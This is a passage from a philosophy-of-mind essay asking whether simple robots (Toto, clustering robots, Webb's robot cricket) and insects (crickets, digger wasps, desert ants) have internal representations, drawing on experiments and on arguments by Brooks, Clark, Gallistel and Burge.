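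*Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots* reports that Mataric tested Toto in a cluttered office in more than 40 trials over two months, recording its path with a marker pen attached to its base. All the nodes in Toto's map check for a match at the same time, so the robot can find its location as quickly with a large map as with a small one. By Kirsh's constant-time test, Toto's current location is explicit. Finding the shortest path takes time proportional to the size of the map.

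Unlike the fridge note, which was separate from its reader, the node that stands for the corridor in Toto is also the mechanism that checks whether the robot is there and works out which way to go next. Brooks describes this as having no distinction between data and process. This design might seem to fail Dennett's definition, which requires both a token and a mechanism that reads it.

But Toto has a stronger claim to representation than Allen's avoid layer. Its node for the bookshelves still exists when the robot is at the other end of the office, and other nodes use it to calculate routes. If someone removes the bookshelves overnight, Toto will still set off in the morning on a route that relies on them, because its map still includes them and is now false. So requiring a token and a user should not mean requiring separate hardware for each, since every node in Toto is a token that also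 uses the other nodes' messages.

Toto has something very like the explicit goal that Brooks wanted to avoid. When the node for the north wall is excited in the right way, Toto heads for that wall, and a higher layer can change the destination by exciting a different node. Brooks accepts that such systems can have goals, make plans and form expectations, but insists that they can do so without central, manipulable or symbolic representations.

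### Robots that make heaps

A robot with much less inside it can also seem to have a goal. In 1996 Marinus Maris and René te Boekhorst reported that robots with hardly any equipment could push scattered objects into heaps. Gauci, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Clustering Objects with Robots That Do Not Compute*, note that these robots had only two infrared sensors, which measured the distance to an object or another robot.

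The robots followed a rule for avoiding obstacles. If the sensor on one side detected something, the robot turned towards the other side. But neither sensor detected an object straight ahead if it fit between them, so the robot drove on and pushed it. When a second object came within range of a sensor, the robot turned away and left the first object close to the second. This produced heaps after many repetitions. The effect depended on the objects being no wider than the gap between the sensors. Maris and te Boekhorst saw no clustering when they used only one robot.

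Melvin Gauci and his colleagues at the University of Sheffield wanted to find out how simple such robots could be. Each of theirs had a single sensor pointing straight ahead, with three possible readings: 0 for nothing or a wall, 1 for an object and 2 for another robot. The sensor gave no distance, so a robot couldn't tell whether it was touching the object it was facing. The robots had no memory of earlier readings and their controllers did no arithmetic. A controller consisted of six numbers between −1 and 1, which set the speed of the left and right wheels for each reading. With made-up speeds, it might look like this:

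| Reading | Left wheel | Right wheel | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing or a wall) | 0.4 | 0.8 | Curves to the left |
| 1 (an object) | 0.8 | 0.4 | Curves to the right |
| 2 (another robot) | 0.1 | 0.6 | Curves sharply to the left |

A robot with these speeds would curve left until an object came into view, then right until the object left its view, then left again. It would tend to travel along the object's edge, nudging the object to the left as it passed.

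The researchers didn't choose the six numbers themselves. They used an evolutionary search, in which a computer tries out many controllers in simulation, keeps the better ones and generates new ones from them. The computer needed a measure of how scattered the objects were, and the researchers used this one:

*u*(*t*) = (1 / 4*r*²) Σ ‖*p*ᵢ − *p̄*‖²

Here *r* is the radius of an object, *p*ᵢ is the position of object *i* at time *t*, and *p̄* is the average position of all the objects. The sum adds the squared distances from that average. For two cylinders with a radius of 5 centimetres whose centres are 50 centimetres apart, each centre is 25 centimetres from the average, so *u* = (25² + 25²) / 100 = 12.5. If the cylinders are touching, each centre is 5 centimetres from the average, so *u* = 0.5.

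The score for a whole run was *U* = Σ *t* *u*(*t*), and lower was better. Multiplying by *t* makes scattered objects count more later in the run, so the best controllers gather the objects quickly and keep them together. Each search ran for 1,000 generations of ten controllers. The computer tested every controller in ten simulated runs, each with two robots and five objects.

The researchers then copied the best controller, unchanged, to real robots about 7 centimetres wide. They put five robots and 20 polystyrene cylinders at random positions in an arena of 4 by 2.25 metres, and let the robots run for ten minutes. Over ten trials, an average of 86.5% of the cylinders ended up in the largest cluster. *Self-organized aggregation without computation* (Gauci, Chen and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar experiment in which 40 robots gathered themselves together, with 98.6% of them ending up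 in one cluster.

In simulation, the tidying robots first moved to the outside of most of the objects, then circled them, pushing each object slightly inwards on contact. Sometimes they spread out to take in objects they had missed. Unlike the robots of Maris and te Boekhorst, one of these robots could tidy up alone.

When the sensor gave the same reading for robots and objects, performance got worse as the number of robots rose, and 40 robots with 50 objects did no better than robots that stood still. In another test, the sensor was made to misread objects and robots at random. Robots that could tell the two apart still helped when 40% of these readings were wrong, but when 50 to 70% were wrong, they left the objects more scattered than before.

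### Where is the goal of tidying?

The sensor readings in Gauci's robots are representations to about the same degree as the angle of the governor's arms. Each reading's function is to indicate what is ahead, and it can be wrong, but it only sets the speed of two wheels. No reading or combination of readings means that the objects are in a heap, or that they should be. The robots also cannot detect that they have finished, and they stopped after ten minutes because the researchers had programmed them to.

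The search program did contain a specification of the aim, a formula the researchers wrote to reward compact heaps. The program calculated the formula's value, *U*, for each controller and used it to choose which ones to keep. Gauci describes the general method as using a search to produce controllers for a group behaviour that the researchers want. Here the search selected six numbers that scored well on the formula, and the robots received those numbers without the formula.

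At the research institute where Shakey had worked, Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling programmed a robot called Flakey by writing down the goals it should try to satisfy. A compiler, a program that translates instructions into a form a machine can run, then turned these descriptions into a network of logic gates. The finished machine might not contain the descriptions at all, but Rosenschein and Kaelbling held that an observer could still legitimately talk about the robot's beliefs and goals.

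Maris and te Boekhorst's robots didn't even have a formula for tidiness. Their rule was for avoiding objects, and heaps formed because it sometimes failed. It failed because the experimenters had chosen objects that would fit between the sensors. The robots would have detected wider objects ahead and turned away. Similarly, the chess program with poor tactics would mostly keep its queen at home against beginners. Nothing in the robots distinguished a successful push from a failed one. The preference for one kind of heap over another also comes from researchers. Song, Kim and Shell point out in *Self-Organized Clustering of Square Objects by Multiple Robots* that researchers usually want heaps in the middle of the floor, but objects can end up mostly around the edges. They therefore gave their robots two extra behaviours for prising boxes away from the walls.

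An interpretationist could still say that Gauci's robots want the objects together. This interpretation predicts where the objects will end up from many different starting positions, and that the robots will often collect a stray object. It doesn't predict that they will keep circling a finished heap, or that they will scatter the objects when their sensors become unreliable. Bennett's unity condition also counts against attributing the desire, because the same three pairs of wheel speeds already explain every case, so the desire doesn't unify cases that would otherwise need separate explanations.

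Chandler's approach gives a more favourable answer because it explains a desire by the function of the behaviour. The search kept those six numbers because they brought objects together, so tidying is arguably the function of what the robots do. Maris and te Boekhorst's robots made heaps only when they failed to avoid something, so tidying is less clearly the function of their avoidance rule. On this approach, the first group of robots might want to tidy up and the second might not, although neither has a token for a tidy floor.

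## A cricket walking to a song and a wasp at its burrow

The people who built Allen, Toto and the tidying robots knew every part inside them, so they could check whether a robot had a token for a landmark or a tidy floor. Biologists mostly have to infer what is inside an insect from what it does, and two famous cases show how easily they can infer too much or too little.

Only male crickets sing. In the field cricket *Gryllus bimaculatus*, the song has a pitch of about 4.8 kilohertz and consists of pulses lasting 15 to 20 milliseconds, with silences of the same length between them. Three to five pulses make a chirp, and the male produces three or four chirps a second. A female can find him in complete darkness, even when other males are singing nearby.

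In a passage that Spitzer quotes, Andy Clark says that a female cricket seems to face a problem with three parts. She has to pick out the song of her own species, work out where it is coming from, and walk there, correcting her course on the way. If she handles these parts separately, she might have one token for the right song and another for its direction. In the 1990s, the roboticist Barbara Webb built a robot cricket capable of phonotaxis, the ability to approach a sound, that didn't divide up the task this way. The first version was made of Lego, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Phonotaxis in crickets and robots*.

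### Linked ears and a turning rule

A cricket's ears are on its front legs, and an air-filled tube connects them. Sound therefore reaches each eardrum from outside and, slightly later, from inside by way of the other ear. Webb and Harrison, in *Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots*, describe an electronic version with two microphones 18 millimetres apart. A circuit delays each microphone's signal by 53 microseconds and subtracts it from the signal at the other.

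Suppose a song at 4.7 kilohertz comes from directly to the left. One cycle lasts about 213 microseconds, so the delay is a quarter of a cycle, or about 53 microseconds. The sound takes about the same time to travel from the left microphone to the right one. At the right ear, the direct sound and the delayed signal from the left arrive together, so subtracting one from the other leaves nothing. At the left ear, the travel time and the delay together make the signal from the right half a cycle late, so its troughs coincide with the peaks of the direct sound. Subtracting a trough raises a peak, so the signal doubles.

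At 9.4 kilohertz, the same two delays add up to a whole cycle, so the signals cancel at both ears and give the robot no information about direction. The ears therefore work best for songs of the right pitch, although no part of the robot checks the pitch.

Four simulated neurons control the turning. Each ear has an auditory neuron, which excites a motor neuron on the same side and weakens the connection between the auditory and motor neurons on the other side. The auditory neuron at the louder ear fires sooner, so it usually determines which way the robot turns. Each connection to a motor neuron weakens quickly with use and recovers after a brief silence, so only the start of each pulse has much effect. It usually takes several pulses to make the motor neuron fire.

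This makes the robot respond only to certain rhythms. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each pulse adds 1 unit of charge to the motor neuron, that the charge halves every 40 milliseconds, and that the neuron fires when it has more than 1.5 units. If the pulses start 40 milliseconds apart, the charge is 1 after the first, 1.5 after the second and 1.75 after the third, so the robot turns. If they start 80 milliseconds apart, the charge never gets above about 1.33, and the robot doesn't turn. When the pulses come very fast, the connection has no time to recover, so the later ones add almost nothing.

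### How the robot performed

In the first tests, the robot could turn on the spot but not move forward, much like a live cricket on a treadmill. It heard songs with pulses that started 18 to 82 milliseconds apart. It followed the speaker at intervals from 26 to 58 milliseconds, most closely between 34 and 50, and ignored faster and slower songs. Female crickets have very similar preferences.

Other experiments had seemed to show that crickets must recognise a song separately from locating it. When a song comes from directly overhead, a female has no reliable cue to its direction, but she still turns as if following it. If the experimenter adds a continuous tone from one side, she turns away from the tone, even though that side is louder. Some biologists concluded that her nervous system filters the sound on each side for the right pattern and then compares the two sides.

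The robot behaved in the same way without doing either. Under the overhead speaker it meandered, because slight differences between its two ear circuits set off turns. When the researchers added the tone, the robot turned to face directly away from it, because the tone filled in the silences on the near side and the motor neurons respond only to sounds with silences in them.

When two speakers played the same song, the robot turned towards one of them, or towards the louder one if their volumes differed. Given a choice between songs with pulses 40 and 60 milliseconds apart, it preferred the faster one, as crickets do. The researchers then put the same ears and neurons on a larger robot, which crossed a room to reach a speaker in 20 of 22 runs. They attributed the two failures mainly to echoes.

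Clark made the robot cricket a popular example among philosophers. Webb (2019), in *The minds of insects*, quotes him as saying it is "not at all obvious" that the robot uses anything worth calling internal representations. In the passage Spitzer quotes, Clark says that live crickets also seem to manage without them. Spitzer would count such mechanisms as tacit representations, like the layers of Brooks's robots.

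Clark seems to be right about the robot. The charge in a motor neuron depends on how closely the sound resembles the song, but it can only trigger a turn to one side, so it is no better a candidate for a representation than the angle of the governor's arms. Four neurons are enough for the robot to do much of what a female cricket does, but she has about 100,000 times as many, so Clark's remark about live crickets needs separate evidence.

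### What crickets have in their heads

Berthold Hedwig's group at Cambridge tested live females on a trackball, which rolls under the cricket's feet and registers even small changes of direction. Poulet and Hedwig (2005), in *Auditory orientation in crickets*, found that females steer slightly towards any pattern of sound, but begin to steer much more strongly within two to five seconds of hearing a male's song. They then also steer towards patterns they would normally ignore, if the experimenter inserts these into the song. Hedwig (2016), in *Sequential Filtering Processes Shape Feature Detection in Crickets*, adds that this readiness fades over several seconds once the song stops.

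In another experiment, the pulses of a song came alternately from the left and the right. Hedwig and Poulet report in *Mechanisms underlying phonotactic steering in the cricket Gryllus bimaculatus* that the crickets steered towards each pulse in turn, taking only 55 to 60 milliseconds to respond.

Webb's four neurons would not do this, because a motor neuron usually needs several well-spaced pulses before it fires. In a live cricket, steering seems to be a fast reflex that responds to almost any sound, while a slower process recognises the song and strengthens the reflex. Webb was right that the steering is simple, but her robot lacked this slower process.

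Ten years later, Schöneich, Kostarakos and Hedwig (2015), in *An auditory feature detection circuit for sound pattern recognition*, described a circuit of five neurons that recognises the song. The first, AN1, carries the pattern of pulses to the brain, where the signal takes two routes. One leads straight to LN3. On the other, LN2 suppresses LN5 for as long as the pulse lasts. When the pulse ends, LN5 rebounds, and the rebound peaks after about 40 milliseconds and excites LN3 as well.

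The pulses of a male's song also start about 40 milliseconds apart. The delayed signal from one pulse therefore reaches LN3 together with the direct signal from the next, and LN3 responds 2.3 times as strongly as it does to a single pulse. This is enough to make the fifth neuron, LN4, fire once or twice. LN4 does not fire in response to a single pulse or to pulses with the wrong spacing. Females walk towards very nearly the same patterns that make LN4 fire.

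So crickets do have a separate circuit for recognising the song, as the three-part description suggested. The robot had matched them on every test in Webb's experiments, just as the adder and the table machine give the same sums, but it worked differently inside. A working model without a token shows that an animal could produce the behaviour without one. To find out whether the animal does, researchers need to look inside it or find a test on which the animal and the model would differ, such as the alternating pulses.

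### Is there a token for the song?

When LN4 fires, it might represent that a male of the right species is singing. It can also fire when a loudspeaker plays the song and no male is there. But a neuron that tracks the song isn't a token unless something uses it, and Webb's robot is a good reason for caution. In the 1980s, a biologist found neurons in the cricket brain that fire faster for songs that crickets follow more readily, and researchers called them recognition neurons. Webb (2001), in *View From the Boundary*, reports that the firing rate of a neuron in her robot also closely matched the robot's preferences, but nothing in the robot used the rate. The robot reacted to the timing of individual pulses, well before anything could have estimated the rate.

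LN4 is a better candidate, because something in the cricket that responds to the same patterns strengthens the steering. Hedwig's review doesn't settle how LN4 is connected to the legs, or whether the adjustment happens in the brain or the thorax. If LN4 makes the adjustment, the steering reflex is the user of its signal. The reflex already works without LN4, so the case looks more like Butlin's ants, in which one mechanism sets off another, than like a kidney responding to a hormone. The heightened readiness to steer also outlasts the song by a few seconds, so it can keep the female on course when an obstacle distorts a chirp.

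Even then, the token would carry very little information. It would not indicate where the male is, which the cricket gets afresh from each pulse, and its only known use would be to make her steer more strongly. Clark could reasonably reply that this is still not worth calling a representation, but his argument would then depend on what the circuit does, and no longer on the success of a robot without such a token.

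Webb later doubted that crickets lack representations, for a different reason. She and Harrison had given the larger robot a reflex found in many insects, which keeps them on a straight course by turning them back whenever the whole scene appears to rotate. Each time the robot turned towards the song, the scene swept past and the reflex turned it away again. They solved this by switching off the reflex during turns. An animal could instead predict how far the scene will move and subtract that from what it sees.

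Fruit flies seem to do something like this. When a tethered fly tries to turn, the neurons behind the reflex receive an internal signal of about the right size to cancel the expected motion. Since the fly can't turn, the signal looks like a false prediction. When a male cricket sings, a well-timed internal signal similarly cancels his auditory neurons' response to each of his own chirps. Clark and Rick Grush had argued that predictions of this kind are the simplest inner states that can usefully be regarded as full-blooded representations. By that standard, even a cricket may have representations, though it probably doesn't use them to recognise songs.

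### The wasp that kept checking

A simple robot made it tempting to conclude that crickets have no representations, and philosophers drew a similar conclusion about the digger wasp *Sphex* from its apparent stupidity. Their source was *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963), by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. A female wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. According to Wooldridge, an experimenter once did this forty times, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

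Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but turns out to be mechanical. Dennett retold the wasp story repeatedly over thirty years, partly to express a common fear about free will, that we may be sphexish too in less obvious ways. Other writers concluded that the wasp has no idea of her goal, or compared her to a calculator adding 10 and 10.

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre did move one wasp's cricket forty times, and others in her colony were just as stubborn. But when he repeated the experiment with another colony of the same species, the wasps began dragging their crickets straight in after a few attempts. Wooldridge probably found the story in a popular biology book from 1931, but he left out the American wasp, described in the same paragraph, that also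 stopped checking its burrow.

The American wasp had belonged to a study by George and Elizabeth Peckham, and three later biologists, Baerends, Teschner and Brockmann, repeated the test on digger wasps. Their results varied a good deal:

| Researchers | Wasp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Peckhams, around 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea* | One wasp, tested on three days, stopped checking after four to seven repeats |
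| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated the check all 15 times and 10 broke off and pulled the prey in |

Of Brockmann's other nine wasps, five gave up looking for their prey and four didn't finish for other reasons. Long repetition does happen, but it is far from universal.

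The wasp's repeated visit to the burrow may also be less foolish than it looks. Some wasps go in to turn round so that they can come out head first, seize the prey and pull it in. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey each time helps to stop it getting stuck, and Teschner suggested that a wasp might have reason to keep checking for parasites. On sandy slopes, prey often slides away even when no experimenter moves it. Teschner watched one wasp lose her caterpillar this way six times. On the seventh attempt, the wasp gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the entrance, and held it back with her legs while she turned round.

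Keijzer suspects that the story has lasted partly because it suits opposite views. Fabre used it to separate instinct from the human mind, and Wooldridge and Dennett used it to suggest that human minds are mechanical too. The experimenter's complete control may also make the wasp stop seeming like an agent.

Even if every wasp had repeated the check forty times, this wouldn't have shown that wasps have no tokens. A robot could store an explicit statement that its burrow needs checking and write it again whenever it found its prey out of place. It would repeat the same loop because it was consulting that statement. The repetition would count against the more specific claim that the wasp remembers finding the burrow clear a moment ago and uses that memory to decide what to do next.

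The wasps that broke out of the loop had not necessarily realised the burrow was safe, because a response can weaken through repetition alone. The connections in Webb's robot weaken after a rapid series of signals. A slower version of the same effect could make a wasp skip the visit after four or five rounds, even if the wasp represented nothing about the burrow.

Baerends found much better evidence in how the wasps bring food to their nests. A female *Ammophila adriaansei* looks after several nests at once, at different stages, and visits a nest without carrying a caterpillar before deciding how much food to bring. Baerends replaced some nests with plaster ones so he could change the number of caterpillars inside. The wasps based how much they brought on what they had found during the visit, and the effect lasted for the rest of that day and into the next.

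The wasp can't see the nest while she hunts, so some state inside her must preserve what she found there. If someone emptied the nest after her visit, that state would be out of date, and she might bring too little food. We therefore have much better reason to call that state a token than anything the cricket test could reveal.

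## A desert ant walking home

A desert ant's memory of where its nest is has to change with every step, unlike a digger wasp's memory of a nest, which can stay the same from her visit until she returns with food. The ant *Cataglyphis fortis* lives on the salt pans of Tunisia, where it searches alone for insects and other small animals that have died in the heat. A trip can cover more than a kilometre and last over an hour, according to *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants*. The ant takes a winding path while it searches, but once it finds food it heads straight for its nest, even though the entrance is hard to see.

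The salt pans have almost no landmarks, and the heat makes scent trails useless. The ant relies mainly on path integration, tracking its position by adding up its own movements. Sailors call the same method dead reckoning.

### Adding up the steps

For each step, the ant needs to register how far it has moved and in which direction. Its position relative to the nest is then the sum

**P** = Σ *d*ᵢ (sin *θ*ᵢ, cos *θ*ᵢ)

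Here *d*ᵢ is the length of step *i*, and *θ*ᵢ is its heading, measured clockwise from north. The first number in **P** is the ant's distance east of the nest, and the second is its distance north. The home vector is −**P**, which has the same length and points the other way.

Suppose an ant walks 10 metres north and then 10 metres east. The first leg adds (0, 10) and the second adds (10, 0), so **P** is (10, 10) and the home vector is (−10, −10). Its length is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1 metres, and it points south-west. If the ant then walks 4 metres south before it finds a dead beetle, **P** becomes (10, 6), and the home vector shortens to about 11.7 metres and turns towards the west.

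The ant needs only the old sum and the latest leg to make that last change, so it can forget the route. An ant that remembered every leg separately would have the same information, but it would have to add up hundreds of steps before setting off. By Kirsh's measure, the running sum makes the way home far more explicit.

### Moving the ant

An ant could also get home by following a smell or recognising the view, without adding anything up. Researchers can rule this out by catching ants and releasing them somewhere unfamiliar. *Ants’ navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience* describes a test with ants caught at a feeder, halfway home, or just before they entered the nest, with about 8, 4 and 0 metres left to go. After release, ants with farther left to go ran farther in the direction that would have taken them home, and then began to search. The ants with 0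 metres left made no such run.

Desert ants can follow the sum even when they are already at the nest entrance. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers carried ants from a food site directly to the entrance. It smelled of the nest, the small landmarks around it were familiar, and nestmates were rushing in and out. The ants still ran away from it, in the direction that would have taken them from the food to the nest. The sum returns to zero only when an ant is inside the nest, whether it walks in or an experimenter forces it in.

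### Errors in the sum

The ants' mistakes offer clues to how they do the addition. In *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis fortis*, Müller and Wehner (1988) had ants walk out along two straight legs with a sharp bend between them, then watched which way they turned for home. They concluded that the ants use a simpler method that only approximates the true vector sum a human navigator would calculate, and that this leads to small systematic errors.

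An ant could approximate the sum by averaging its headings, giving longer legs more weight. For 10 metres north (0°) and 10 metres east (90°), this gives 45°, which is exactly right. For 10 metres north and 5 metres east, it gives (10 × 0° + 5 × 90°) / 15 = 30°, but the true direction is about 26.6°. An ant using this method would miss its nest by about 70 centimetres, on the same side every time.

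An ant following a smell would have no reason to make such errors, because they depend on the shape of a route it is no longer on. As with the adder and the table machine, we can learn something about the mechanism from its mistakes that we couldn't learn from correct answers. Lee and Kim (2013), in *Neural population coding of movement direction for path integration*, suggest that ants may still find the nest efficiently despite these errors, by combining a slightly wrong vector with what they see.

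In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf changed the length of the ants' legs to find out how ants measure distance, and this produced much larger errors. Effort seemed an unlikely measure, since ants judge distance well whatever load they carry. Vision could play only a small part, because ants can also judge distance in complete darkness.

The researchers trained ants to walk 10 metres along a metal channel from the nest to a feeder. They caught them at the feeder, glued pig bristles to the legs of some as stilts, and cut the legs of others short to make stumps. Each ant then received some food and walked home along a parallel channel that had no nest in it. A homing ant that has gone far enough makes a sharp U-turn and starts running back and forth, so the researchers used its first six turning points to locate the centre of its search. They later put the ants back in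 the nest and tested them again after they had walked out to the feeder on their altered legs. Each group had 25 ants, and these are the median distances:

| Legs | First test: altered at the feeder | Second test: altered before setting out |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |
| Normal, for comparison | 10.20 m | – |

The ants evidently register something like the number of strides they take on the way out, then take about the same number back. Films of other ants showed that a normal stride was 13.0 millimetres, so 10.20 metres would take about 785 strides. The same number of strides would carry an ant about 6.7 metres on stumps, where the average stride was 8.6 millimetres, and about 11.6 metres on stilts, where it was 14.8 millimetres.

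The ants on stilts went much farther than that. Ants take longer strides when they run faster, and the researchers showed that a high speed would raise the prediction to 14.25 metres. But the ants on stilts had walked slightly more slowly than normal ones, so this correction isn't very convincing. In a follow-up, the same team compared strides taken at the same frequency and reported that the predictions then matched the distances.

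It is less obvious what the ants on stilts were wrong about. They took roughly the right number of strides, so if their inner state was only about strides, they made no mistake. If it was about distance, it became false on the way, because after 10 metres it still represented the nest as some way ahead. Millikan's theory favours the second reading, because the mechanism that uses the state has the function of bringing the ant to its nest, and it succeeds only if the nest is at the corresponding distance. Stride count was a reliable guide to distance while ants evolved, since their legs stayed the same length throughout a trip.

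### Where the sum might be

Most of what biologists know about the machinery comes from fruit flies and bees, which have the same navigation centre as the ant, the central complex. In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman held a fly by the head and let it walk on a ball in a virtual reality arena. Activity in a ring of neurons in the middle of the fly's brain tracked its heading like a compass needle, using both visual landmarks and the fly's own turns.

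Path integration also needs something to accumulate distance. Hempel de Ibarra, in *Insect navigation*, describes a model with eight memory units, each of which stores the insect's position along one of eight compass directions. If the insect is at distance *r* in direction *φ*, the unit for direction *α* stores *r* cos(*φ* − *α*). For the ant that walked 10 metres north and then 10 metres east, the units would hold these values:

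| | N | NE | E | SE | S | SW | W | NW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 m north | 10 | 7.1 | 0 | −7.1 | −10 | −7.1 | 0 | 7.1 |
| Added by 10 m east | 0 | 7.1 | 10 | 7.1 | 0 | −7.1 | −10 | −7.1 |
| Total | 10 | 14.1 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −14.1 | −10 | 0 |

Each unit adds only its own two numbers, and the totals again form a wave. The wave peaks at north-east, the ant's direction from the nest, and its height is the ant's distance from the nest, 14.1 metres. Real neurons can't fire at a negative rate, so they would have to store these values as amounts above or below some baseline.

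Insects also seem to have a circuit that uses such a vector. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* describes neurons in the fly that appear to encode the direction the animal wants to go, relative to its inner compass. They change the balance between pairs of steering neurons, which turn the fly left or right. If the goal is south-west and the fly is facing south, the circuit should turn it to the right.

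Nobody has yet identified the cells that hold the running sum. In flies, certain neurons combine speed with heading, and interfering with them disrupted path integration. In one influential model, neurons of this kind also store the sum by exciting one another. But Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues mapped the connections between the neurons in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex* (2021) and found little evidence of the wiring this model requires.

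Pisokas, Rössler and colleagues (2022), in *Anesthesia disrupts distance, but not direction, of path integration memory*, chilled ants until they lost awareness of their surroundings and stopped moving, then let them recover and released them. In one test, they caught Australian jack jumper ants at the foot of the trees where they feed, cooled them for 30 minutes and put them down in an unfamiliar place. The ants set off in the right direction but stopped too soon. Yilmaz, Gagnon and colleagues (2022), in *Cold-induced anesthesia impairs path integration memory in dung beetles*, found much the same in beetles after ten minutes on ice. After an hour on ice, the beetles walked off in all directions.

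The eight-unit model explains the result without assuming that insects store distance and direction separately. If cooling reduces every stored value by the same proportion, the wave gets lower but its peak stays in the same place. A home vector of (−10, −10) that loses 40% becomes (−6, −6), which still points south-west but is only 8.5 metres long. If each number instead shrank by a fixed amount, most vectors would change direction. For example, if each number shrank by 3, a vector of (−10, −4) would become (−7, −1), and the ant would set off about 14 degrees off course.

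The experiments are also evidence against one kind of token, a number held as activity circulating among neurons. Prolonged cooling interrupts that activity and should have wiped out the memory. Pisokas and colleagues conclude that the ant more likely stores the vector through some molecular change in its cells.

### Gallistel's case

The psychologist Randy Gallistel thinks path integration shows why a brain must contain representations. In *Learning and Representation* (2008), he distinguishes signals, which carry information from one place to another, from symbols, which carry it forward in time. The nerve impulses that register an ant's latest stride are brief signals, and the ant must add the information they carry to the sum of its earlier strides. So something must preserve that sum in a form the brain can read and add to.

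Gallistel also requires a representation to be more than a stored trace. The addition in the brain has to parallel what happens in the world, where each movement adds to the ant's displacement, and the animal has to use that parallel to guide its behaviour, as the ant does when it walks home. He contrasts this view with theories on which experience simply rewires the brain to produce better behaviour, and he complains that such theories included no proposals for how altered connections could specify the coordinates of a remembered place.

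That complaint is now out of date. Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019), in *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, proposed that when an insect finds food, a memory neuron adjusts its connections to the cells that hold the running sum, so that each connection's strength matches the value in one cell. When the neuron later becomes active, it subtracts the whole stored vector at once. This is still a model, but Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, point to 15 to 20 cells on each side of a bumblebee's brain whose anatomy fits it. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* suggests that flies use connection strengths in a similar way, to store the direction from which they entered a plume of scent. If these proposals are right, connections between neurons can provide the readable memory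 that Gallistel expected, though he thought they couldn't.

Gallistel also insisted that the memory must not leak, since an animal whose sum shrank over time would represent itself as getting closer to home while sitting still. Hempel de Ibarra notes that when experimenters keep ants from returning home, the ants' vector memories do decay over hours and days, losing the distance before the direction. As this happens, a captive ant gradually comes to misrepresent where it is. This doesn't refute Gallistel, because a written record such as a ship's log can fade too.

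The best evidence that ants store and reuse vectors comes from experiments with food sites. Voegeli and colleagues trained ants to visit two feeders in separate channels, whose uniform walls hid the surroundings. Feeder A was 4.5 metres from the nest, and feeder B was 5.7 metres from it in a direction 45° from A, so the feeders were about 4.1 metres apart. The ants had never walked from one to the other. After ten training runs, the researchers removed the food from A and opened a new channel that passed through A and led towards B in one direction.

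Of 60 ants, 40 made their first U-turn on B's side, and they shifted increasingly towards B as they searched. Among 17 ants that knew only feeder A, the first turns split 8 to 9. The two-thirds majority is modest, but another result makes it more convincing. The narrow strip of sky above a channel distorts an ant's compass by an amount that depends on the time of day. The researchers calculated where B would seem to be to an ant with that distortion, and the ants' searches peaked closer to this place than to B's real position.

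An ant could find the shortcut by subtracting one stored vector from the other. The researchers prefer a simpler explanation, in which the ant recalls the vector for B and walks until its running sum matches that vector. Either way, the ant must compare or combine a stored vector with another vector, whereas a governor does nothing like this with the angle of its arms.

### Burge's objection

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge denies that all this amounts to representing where home is. Lande's *O Ant, Where Art Thou?* explains his argument with two childhood memories. Lost in a large shop, Lande walked to a wall and followed it to the exit. Another time, he and other children searched for a hidden piece of matzo while the adults called out "warm" or "cold". Both methods work, and neither requires any idea of where the exit or the matzo is. Salmon find their mating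 grounds in the second way, by following a scent as it gets stronger.

The ant's method is more sophisticated, but Burge thinks the same lesson applies. The ant registers the pattern of polarised light falling on its eyes and information that corresponds to distance, such as the strain on its joints since it left home. Later it turns until the pattern is right and walks until its joints have undergone enough strain. We can explain its return without supposing that it has any idea of home.

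The two childhood examples don't support this very well. If the adults had stopped calling, the children would have had nothing to guide them, because only the adults knew where the matzo was. An ant carried to unfamiliar ground gets no outside help but still runs to a definite spot. It has an internal state that specifies a distance and a direction, which the children did not have.

Burge's point about joints and light is more serious, because it suggests that the state is about the ant's own body and eyes. But Voegeli and colleagues report that the ant gets its direction from the sky, the Earth's magnetic field and the wind, and its distance from its strides and the movement of the ground across its view. All of these feed into one vector. Strained joints and a moving image have little in common except that both indicate how far the ant has gone, so distance seems a better candidate for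 the content than either.

Burge could reply that a thermostat with two kinds of thermometer would still be a thermostat. He thinks a state can covary with something and have a function without being a representation, and the example of the governor showed why someone might think so. Lande leaves open what would show that an ant has an idea of home. The shortcut experiment partly answers this, because ants used stored positions to make a journey for which they had no practised sequence of turns and steps. It probably wouldn't satisfy Burge, who could describe the ant as registering a second set of quantities and walking until the two sets match.

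### Must something stand in for an absent nest?

In 1994, Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio gave a general reason to expect representations in cases like this one. They accepted that the governor and Brooks's robots might work without any, but pointed out that such devices always receive a suitable signal from the thing they respond to. They called other tasks "representation-hungry" because these tasks concern things that are absent or have no distinctive signal of their own. A monkey may avoid fighting a rival because it once saw the rival groom a powerful female. The grooming is over, so it seems something in the monkey must stand in for it.

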